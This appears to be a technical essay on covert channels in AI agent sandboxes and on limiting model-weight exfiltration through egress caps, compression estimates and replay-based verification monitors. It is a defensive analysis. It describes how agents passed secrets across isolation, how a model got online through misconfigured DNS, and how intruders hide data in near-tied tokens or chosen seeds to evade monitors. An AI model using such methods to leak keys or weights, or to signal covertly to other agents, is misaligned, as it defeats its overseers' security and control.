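| Uses per second | Error rate | Capacity in bits per second | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
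|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.3 | 48 seconds |
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 40% | 0.29 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 40% | 0.029 | 2.4 hours |

Noise slows a covert channel but doesn't close it. At ten uses a second, a channel that gets four signals in ten wrong still leaks the key within 15 minutes.

Gligor advises estimating a covert channel's highest possible rate, with only the sender and receiver running on the machine. Other programs can reduce the rate by up to about 75%, but they may not be running overnight. An operator can rely on noise it adds itself, as long as nobody can switch it off, but shouldn't count on noise from other programs.

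The rates of parallel channels also add up. A hundred channels of one bit per second each can together carry 100 bits per second, but an assessor who checks them one at a time would find only slow channels.

### Removing, slowing and auditing

The surest way to remove a channel is to stop sharing the resource. If each agent has a fixed amount of disk space, nothing it stores affects the space available to the others. This can waste space, since one agent may run out while another's share sits empty. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) extends this approach, calling for fundamental changes to the design of machines that handle several levels of secrecy, so that programs get their resources in advance or separately.

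Some hardware can't be divided, but programs can take turns on it. Gligor describes a scheduler that runs programs at the same time only if they have the same security level. This has little effect on performance when most of the waiting programs are at one level, but when every program has a different level, all but one of the processors sit idle.

A well-placed delay can slow a covert channel with little effect on normal performance. For example, a pause before a "disk full" error barely affects normal operation, because the error is rare, but it greatly slows anyone who relies on the error to receive signals. Another method, fuzzy time, gives programs a slightly randomised clock so that they can't time things accurately. It slowed a VAX, a common computer of the period, by only 5% to 6%. Gligor recommends making delays adjustable, because faster hardware will speed up the channel too.

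Auditing means recording enough to detect when a channel is used and to identify both parties. But the same operation can be innocent or part of a signal, depending on its details and the state of the system, and ordinary logs often omit the shared property that would distinguish the two. If the sender encrypts the information first, auditors can't tell from the log what leaked. Gligor also warns that some timing channels are impractical to audit. Auditing therefore suits slow channels that are impractical to remove, but it's a poor substitute for removing a fast one.

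### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a well-known defence against a timing channel that operators can't simply remove. The channel can arise when a low-security system sends messages to a high-security one that must not send anything back. As Kang and Moskowitz explain in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, such a link is unreliable without acknowledgements, because the sender doesn't know whether a message arrived. But acknowledgements travel in the forbidden direction. Even if they are all identical, a program on the high-security side could send information by varying when it acknowledges each message.

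The Pump is a trusted device between the two systems. It stores each message from the low side in a buffer, and the high side collects messages at its own pace. The Pump, not the high side, acknowledges each message to the low side. It does so after a random delay, and the average delay follows the high side's recent average speed.

Suppose the high side takes 20 to 80 milliseconds to handle a message. On a direct link, the low side would see each of those times. If the Pump averages the last 50 response times, changing one from 20 to 80 milliseconds moves the average by only 1.2 milliseconds, which the low side would have to detect among random waits of around 50 milliseconds.

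A fixed wait would leak even less, but if it were too short, messages would arrive faster than the high side could handle them and the buffer would fill up. If it were long enough for the slowest case, the link would always be slow. A wait that follows the average keeps the link fast and reliable, but leaks a little when the high side changes speed for long enough. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) models the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback, which can put an upper limit on how much still leaks.

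An isolated agent that receives documents from an outside supplier has much the same problem, since the supplier's system needs confirmation that each document has arrived. A trusted queue can send the confirmations, so that the agent's speed doesn't determine when they leave. The queue protects only these confirmations, so any written answers the agent sends to the supplier need their own controls.

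### What the Orange Book allowed

The US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, included guidelines on acceptable rates.

| Estimated rate | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that calls itself secure |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Remove the channel or bring it down to 1 where practical, and be able to audit it |
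| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but be able to audit it |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | No action needed |

The figure of 100 bits per second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as its normal output. Gligor's guide also recommended removing channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible, which is somewhat stricter than the table suggests.

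The Orange Book allowed some leakage through covert channels because many slow channels were built deep into the design of useful systems. Closing all of them would have slowed the machines for everyone, and in most settings the remaining risk didn't seem great enough to justify that. Auditing was meant to let operators detect serious leaks through the channels that remained. However, the rules required only the ability to audit, which, as Gligor notes, made auditing a weaker deterrent.

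Gligor also criticised the thresholds because they didn't follow from any particular security policy. He compared two systems. The first holds 10,000 satellite images, each about two million bits, and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. That is 100 times the Orange Book's limit, but in an hour the channel would leak only about 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total, and such long use would probably show up in an audit. The second system creates 64-bit encryption keys that are valid for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second, at the bottom of the Orange Book's range, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. For that system, he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before it had fully leaked.

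This criticism is right, and it applies even more strongly to AI systems, which hold both very small and very large secrets. The thresholds still help sort a long list of channels, but an operator shouldn't approve a channel just because its rate is below 1.

### How long each secret takes to leak

The time is the size of the secret divided by the rate.

| Secret | Size | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
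|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no signal | 1 bit | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| A note of 1,000 characters | 8,000 bits | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

Someone guarding weights can therefore give slow covert channels a low priority and concentrate on ordinary network connections, since a one-gigabit-per-second link could carry the same terabyte in a little over two hours. But even the slowest channels in the table have to be taken seriously by anyone guarding keys or passwords. The same is true for anyone who wants to stop agents from coordinating, because a single bit could be enough to tell another agent when to act.

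There are two exceptions to the reassuring figures for weights. First, many channels could run in parallel. Ten thousand channels of 100 bits per second could together carry a terabyte in about 93 days. That would require a very large number of cooperating programs, and receivers in the same data centre would still have to send the terabyte out over the network, where a limit on outgoing data could stop them. Second, and more likely, a channel far too slow for the weights could leak a key, which might let a thief download them over a fast connection.

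Replacing keys often is a simple defence. If a random 256-bit key is valid for 15 minutes, a channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak at most 90 bits of it before it expires. The remaining 166 bits are far too many to guess. A better defence is to keep the key outside the sandbox and have a trusted program there add it to approved requests, so that the agent never has a key to leak.

### Applying the analysis to agent sandboxes

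A covert channel needs a receiver, so the operator should first identify the possible receivers. If every agent on a server works for the same user on the same confidential project, signals between them may do little harm, unless the operator relies on the agents to check one another's work. The danger is greater if an outside customer can rent space on the server, or if one of the agents has internet access.

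**Separate hardware.** Agents on separate servers share far fewer resources. Few operators need to give every agent its own server, which would be very expensive. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks, ten to a server, and 20 of the tasks handle keys or other valuable secrets. Giving each of those 20 its own server raises the total from 100 servers to 118, compared with 1,000 if every task had its own. Tasks that are allowed to see the same secrets can also share a server, which reduces the cost further.

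Separate hardware doesn't help much if agents still share a file store, job queue and software library, because each shared service is a possible covert channel. An operator can often replace a shared service with a read-only copy for each agent, or set fixed quotas so that one agent's use doesn't affect another's. A service that has to stay shared should return as little as possible about its own state. For example, an agent usually needs to know that its job has finished, but rarely how many other jobs are waiting.

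An ordinary DNS server forwards requests for unfamiliar site names to other servers on the internet, so a sandbox that allows these requests isn't offline, even if it blocks every website. A safer lookup service answers only for a short list of approved names and refuses all other requests without forwarding them. The operator should test this from inside the sandbox, since a firewall rule that looks correct may not cover every route.

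**Offline copies of the web.** An agent can practise searching and reading on stored pages instead of live ones. Its requests then go no further than the operator's server, and it can't submit a form to a real website by mistake. The copy will be out of date and won't include most pages that require a login, so it suits training and testing better than tasks like booking a flight. If several agents share the copy, they should not be able to add pages to it or see what others have read.

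These measures don't restrict what an agent writes in its approved output, where it could hide a message in ordinary-looking text.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, reported that agents told to test the company's isolation had exchanged test secrets across it under favourable conditions. Most of the relevant tests gave the agents hints, and most of the channels were slow and hard to use, according to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The result is therefore good evidence that the isolation had gaps, but weak evidence that agents would look for them during ordinary work.

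OpenAI had begun to reduce sharing before it published these results. In August, after its test models breached the AI company Hugging Face, it reorganised its research systems to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company cut standing privileges, meaning access that accounts keep even when they aren't using it, and expanded its security logs. The company also strengthened network controls so that an intruder who took over one task wouldn't automatically gain wider network access.

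Despite those changes, there was another incident on 20 September, when an internal model got online during training through a misconfigured DNS server. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. The incident is a good reason to test name lookup separately from web access.

The October measures cover most of the options in covert channel analysis. OpenAI removed live web access from all training of its most advanced models, which now search and browse a stored copy. It sent fixes for the flaws its agents had found to the open-source projects behind much of the world's sandboxing software, including gVisor, Kata Containers and the Linux kernel, so other operators can get them by installing updates. It also added monitoring for hidden signals between tasks.

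Some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and observe its tests. Each belongs in the matrix like any other shared resource, with an estimated rate and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens on the tests, and its agents found no easy way to escape undetected by its monitors. Most companies couldn't afford a search nearly as thorough. But the tests covered only what current models could find in one company's systems, and OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws it doesn't yet know about. Other operators can't assume the result applies to their own sandboxes, and OpenAI will need to repeat the tests whenever it has a stronger model or changes the underlying software.

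## Limiting what can leave the servers that hold model weights

Slow covert channels would take thousands of years to carry a terabyte of model weights, so a thief needs a faster route. Every company that sells access to a model has such a route, because the servers that run the model send answers to customers all day.

### Why weights are a special case

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that this size might help the defender. If a company set a low enough cap on the total upload from its model servers, even an intruder in full control of them couldn't get the weights out, while customers would still get their answers. Most stolen secrets are much smaller, and a cap would do little to protect something like a list of informants, which fits in an email.

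*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, makes the same point about size, but adds that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's basic design. The design is much harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorise it and many employees need to know it. Few people need to read the weights directly, since most work only involves running the model. A company can therefore put the weights behind software that runs the model but makes them difficult to copy.

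### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five levels by the attackers that each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
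| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's security measures for each level add to those of the levels below. At SL3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software that reduces the risk of copying. At SL4, hardware limits the output rate, because RAND doesn't trust software alone to stop state hackers. The company also tries to steal its own weights to test its defences. At SL5, all copies except those serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection, and the model always takes the same time to answer so that attackers can't learn anything from response times.

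RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities that companies could build with proven technology, including data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. But these facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They wouldn't suit a public chatbot that its owner updates every few weeks.

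Companies don't generally announce their security level. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading labs were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on the output rate. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would not stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use. Who is right depends partly on how much data a company needs to send out.

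### Anthropic's egress limits

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 new security controls. Most followed established practice, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the egress limits around model weights as more experimental. With these limits, security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". They have already helped by making the company find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Over time, it expects the limits to become so low that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being caught. Eventually, it may have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how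 long a theft would take.

The controls are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which covers criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state hacking and insiders without access to the systems that process weights. The standard excludes state hackers who target Anthropic specifically. It also excludes insiders who have access to those systems, which makes it somewhat narrower than RAND's SL3. Anthropic has a separate control for staff with that access. They must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time.

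OpenAI's October 2026 changes, which cut its most advanced training off from the live web, also restrict outgoing connections. But they mainly address what agents might do during training, and a server that answers customers can't be offline in the same way.

### How long a theft would take

The basic estimate is

time = size of the weights ÷ (permitted outflow × share the intruder can use)

Suppose a company's model weights take up one terabyte and the servers that hold them can send out at most one terabyte a day. An intruder who used the whole allowance could steal the weights in one day, but no customer would get an answer and somebody would soon notice. Using a tenth of the allowance would take ten days, and using a hundredth would take 100.

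The limit has to be higher than average traffic because demand varies. If the company normally sends one terabyte a day but sets the limit at two, an intruder can use the spare terabyte without delaying anyone's answer. A daily total that permits short bursts leaves less spare capacity than a constant limit high enough for the busiest minute. Giving each data centre its own limit also helps. If ten data centres each hold the weights and can each send a tenth of a terabyte a day, an intruder in one of them needs ten days to send one terabyte, even using that data centre's whole allowance.

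Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, applied a more detailed version of the formula to a model of roughly GPT-4's size. They assumed that the model's 1.8 trillion weights take up 3.6 terabytes and that an intruder sends data to accomplices by hiding it in ordinary answers. In their worst case, the accomplices control 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of what each account receives is hidden data. The table shows the resulting times for the full weights and for a copy 32 times smaller.

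| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Copy 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

An account with video receives about 38,500 times as much data as one with only text, so Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and sound. The language model's servers would then need an allowance only for text. The company can lower that allowance further by compressing the text before it leaves.

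Extra time helps only if someone is looking for the intruder. If the chance of detection is *p* per day and the theft takes *T* days, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues assumed that *p* was 0.1%. In the text-only case, the theft of the smaller copy would then succeed 83% of the time despite taking six months. If *p* were 2%, the same theft would succeed only about 2% of the time. The formula keeps *p* constant, although an intruder who sends more data would probably be easier to detect.

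### Why the full size is the wrong starting point

The right-hand column of the table reflects Brown and colleagues' main finding. A company needs a copy of its model that works immediately, but a thief can take a much smaller, damaged copy and repair it later with some more training. A limit on outgoing data based on the full size of the weights is therefore too loose.

How much smaller the copy could be is less certain. The abstract by Brown and colleagues gives a range of 16 to 100 times with "minimal trade-offs", but the best direct evidence comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights. After compression and repair, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold.

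A model with 7 billion weights lost more accuracy, with its score falling from 70.5% to 65.5% when compressed about fivefold and to 48.5% when compressed about 11-fold. It also received much less repair training, which may explain some of the difference. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights. They measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the repaired model worked, so that figure is not established. Still, the measurements suggest that larger models might be easier to compress, which would make limits on outgoing data less effective at protecting the most valuable models.

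A company should base its limit on outgoing data on the size of the smallest copy of the weights that would still be worth stealing. It can find that size by testing its own model. Until it does, it seems prudent to assume that a copy at least 14 times smaller than the original would be worth stealing. Training the weights to resist compression helped little in the tests, making compression only 3% to 10% more costly.

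Brown and colleagues were more optimistic about forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record which server a copy came from and when. These could help a company identify a stolen model and trace the breach, though they don't prevent theft. The marks are easy to add and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens of text. But repairing the compressed models took 50 million to a billion tokens, so that test doesn't show whether a watermark would survive the kind of theft the paper describes. The researchers also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the marks.

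### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

An egress limit restricts how much data leaves the servers but not what the data contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce how much weight data an intruder could hide in the model's answers.

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same numbers. A trusted machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. An intruder who uses the model's answer to carry data has to change some of those tokens.

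The check works as follows:

1. A gateway between the model servers and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate verification server selects some of these records at random, so that nobody can predict which answers it will check.
3. The verification server runs the trusted model over the prompt and the logged answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
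4. It scores each token by how easily harmless numerical differences could explain it, and reports the suspicious ones to the security team.

In step 3, the verification server continues from the logged answer even after a mismatch. Otherwise, one changed word would make everything after it different. Because the whole answer already exists, the server can check all positions at once, which uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently as generating the answer did.

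Harmless differences arise because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling. This rarely matters, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the answers, only one next token ever appeared. With a smaller model on their own server, where they controlled the load, the figure was 99.8%.

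The verification server has to accept tokens that rounding could explain, which leaves the intruder some choice. The amount of information that can pass is limited by the number of acceptable tokens at each position:

hidden information ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

A token position can carry one bit of hidden data if verification accepts two tokens there, and none if it accepts only one. A 500-token answer with two acceptable tokens at ten positions and one at the other 490 can therefore carry at most ten bits. An intruder who could choose freely among about 65,000 tokens at each position would have 16 bits per token, or 8,000 in total, so verification leaves about 0.1% of the original capacity. This kind of limit is valuable because it applies however the intruder hides the data.

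### What the 200-fold slowdown means

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With verification, tokens from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could carry less than 0.5% of the information that unrestricted tokens could, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long.

The 0.5% figure is relative to an intruder who can send any tokens, including obvious gibberish that a simple filter for strange text would already stop. Brown and colleagues estimate that someone could hide at most about five bits per word in natural-looking text, or nearly four per token. Compared with that, cutting the rate to 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token, slows the intruder by a factor of 40 to 50, which would still be a large improvement for most companies.

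The paper also gives two different false-positive rates, below 10⁻² (1%) in its abstract and 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in its list of contributions. The graphs use percentages, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure. The rate applies to each token, so an honest 500-token answer would produce five false flags on average at 1%, while a rate of 0.01% would produce one in every 20 such answers.

The paper's example of a one-terabyte model has a similar problem with units. It says that with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, verification extends the theft from about one day to over 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is an eighth of a terabyte, so the theft would take eight days without verification and more than 1,600 with it. The one-day figure is correct if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes, which matches the terabyte a day that the paper assumes elsewhere. With either unit, verification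 makes the theft take over 200 times as long.

Compression changes the result much more than the choice of units does. The next table shows the results if the 200-fold slowdown is accurate and the intruder can use all the permitted traffic.

| Defence for a one-terabyte model | Full weights | Copy 14 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | Under 2 hours |
| The same limit with verification | 200 days | 14 days |
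| Limit of 0.1 terabytes a day with verification | 5.5 years | 5 months |

If stealing the weights took five years, the model would be obsolete before the theft finished. If it took two weeks, a security team would have a reasonable chance to respond, but much less time than the headline figure of five years. A company therefore benefits from combining a tight egress limit with verification.

The verification server doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The server may still fail to recognise these answers, since a careful intruder might change only a few tokens, each to an alternative the model rated almost equally likely.

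### Combining evidence across answers

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens but left each company to decide how many suspicious ones should trigger an alarm. This threshold is hard to set. A company that requires overwhelming evidence in a single answer will miss an intruder who leaks only a little in each one. With a lower threshold, some of the millions of honest answers it checks will look suspicious by chance and trigger false alarms.

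*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method that adds up evidence across answers. It looks for mismatches where the seed clearly favoured one token, because rounding is unlikely to explain them. It first measures how often these mismatches occur in honest answers, then checks for an increase.

The method resembles a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each answer arrives, that it will contain such a mismatch. If the server is honest, the odds never favour the gambler. The chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is then at most one in 200, however long the game lasts. After each answer, the update is

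new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest answers contain mismatches 10% of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so honest traffic doesn't increase the evidence on average.

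The actual monitor averages seven such bets, each with a different definition of a clear mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%. Half of that allows for an unlucky run of honest answers, and the other half for the possibility that the estimates of *q* were too low.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two kinds of intruder. The weaker one doesn't know the seed, so many of its changes fall where rounding can't explain them. The stronger one knows the seed and changes only nearly tied tokens. They tested the stronger intruder at rates of roughly 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 bits per token, with some variation between models. Each test used 1,000 streams of 250 answers.

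| Model | Weaker intruder: median answers before the alarm | Stronger, lowest rate: streams detected | Stronger, middle rate: streams detected | Stronger, highest rate: streams detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor detected the weaker intruder in every stream and never raised a false alarm. Its results against the stronger intruder depended heavily on the model. Even without an intruder, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold slowdown, and OLMoE produced more of the mismatches that rounding seldom causes, which made the intruder harder to detect. Both models send each token through only some of their components, and small rounding differences might change which ones they use. But four models are too few to establish this as the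 cause.

The monitor raised no alarm at the highest rate of hidden data tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day would leak about one gigabyte a day if every answer carried hidden data. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years, but a copy 14 times smaller would take about 75 days.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier scoring rule from Rinberg and colleagues, which labels a token "suspicious" if the seed made it unlikely and "dangerous" if it also ranked low among the model's own choices. With an alarm set to go off at the first dangerous token, the rule flagged 98% to 100% of honest streams and none of the weaker intruder's. That intruder chose only tokens the model considered likely, while honest random sampling occasionally picked unlikely ones.

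This result shows that a low error rate per token isn't enough for a practical alarm. Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about seven dangerous tokens in a stream of 70,000 honest ones, roughly the length of the Qwen3-30B-A3B streams. But the result is a poor reason to reject the earlier work, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed sounding an alarm at the first dangerous token.

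The new monitor also needs testing under more realistic conditions. The researchers ran one request at a time, and a busy commercial server would probably produce more harmless mismatches. They also drew all 1,000 streams from the same 250 answers, so the streams weren't independent trials. The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software resemble those used to measure honest behaviour. After any major change, the company has to measure again when it knows the server is honest.

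A larger set of honest answers would probably make the monitor more sensitive. The researchers estimated *q* from 125 answers for each model. With so few, even a type of mismatch that never appeared could plausibly occur in up to 5.6% of honest answers, by their method. With 10,000 answers, that figure would fall below 0.1%. This wouldn't help where honest mismatches really are common, but a company that handles millions of requests a day could easily make the improvement.

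### What replaying tokens can't check

Replay compares the tokens in an answer, so it can't detect data hidden in the timing or size of the packets that carry them. Rinberg and colleagues assume the intruder has no such side channels. They recommend closing these channels separately by sending packets at a steady rate and padding them, which also helps hide a conversation's topic from outsiders.

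Their guarantee also depends on several other conditions:

- **The log is complete and accurate.** An intruder who can send an answer without logging it, or log a different one, avoids the check. Every outgoing message should also match an incoming request.
- **The verification server is honest.** It needs a separate system that the same intruder can't easily take over. It also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs its own, much tighter egress limit. This should be easy to enforce, because it only has to report its results.
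- **Nobody can choose the seeds.** An intruder who tries many seeds and sends the most useful answer can pass the replay perfectly. The main part of the paper allows outside users to set seeds, but its appendix on trust assumptions rules out any influence over them. Companies should follow the appendix.
- **The trusted machine selects tokens in the same way.** The tests didn't cover speculative decoding. Some versions accept a wider range of tokens and could leave more room for hidden data.

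The log creates a privacy problem too. Replay needs the prompt and the answer, which a provider that offers zero data retention has promised not to keep. The provider would have to finish the check before returning the answer, store the log on the customer's side, or exclude those customers and leave their traffic unchecked.

Weights can also leave by other routes, such as an employee copying them to outside storage or a thief taking a backup. Verification doesn't prevent these, and it doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's normal outputs. It's therefore most useful as one of several defenses. It can also find faulty servers and software bugs, which may make its cost easier to justify to a company that has never had a theft.

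### Why small secrets remain exposed

Limits based on the size of the weights don't protect something as small as an encryption key. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker intruder's estimated rate was 0.12 bits per token, and honest answers averaged about 280 tokens. Each answer could carry about 34 bits, enough to leak a 256-bit key in eight answers, while the monitor's median alarm came after 14 answers. The stronger intruder would need about 30 answers at the highest rate tested, and the monitor never detected it. These are ideal rates, so a real leak would probably be slower, but even at a tenth of the rate, the key would leak within a day on a busy service.

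A leaked encryption key can also give access to the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a storage system and then needs to get only the key out of the protected servers. Companies should therefore keep backup keys off the servers that answer customers and apply egress limits to backup storage as well.

Some small secrets have to be on those servers. A model has to process a customer's prompt to answer it, so an intruder on the server can read any password or diagnosis in the prompt.
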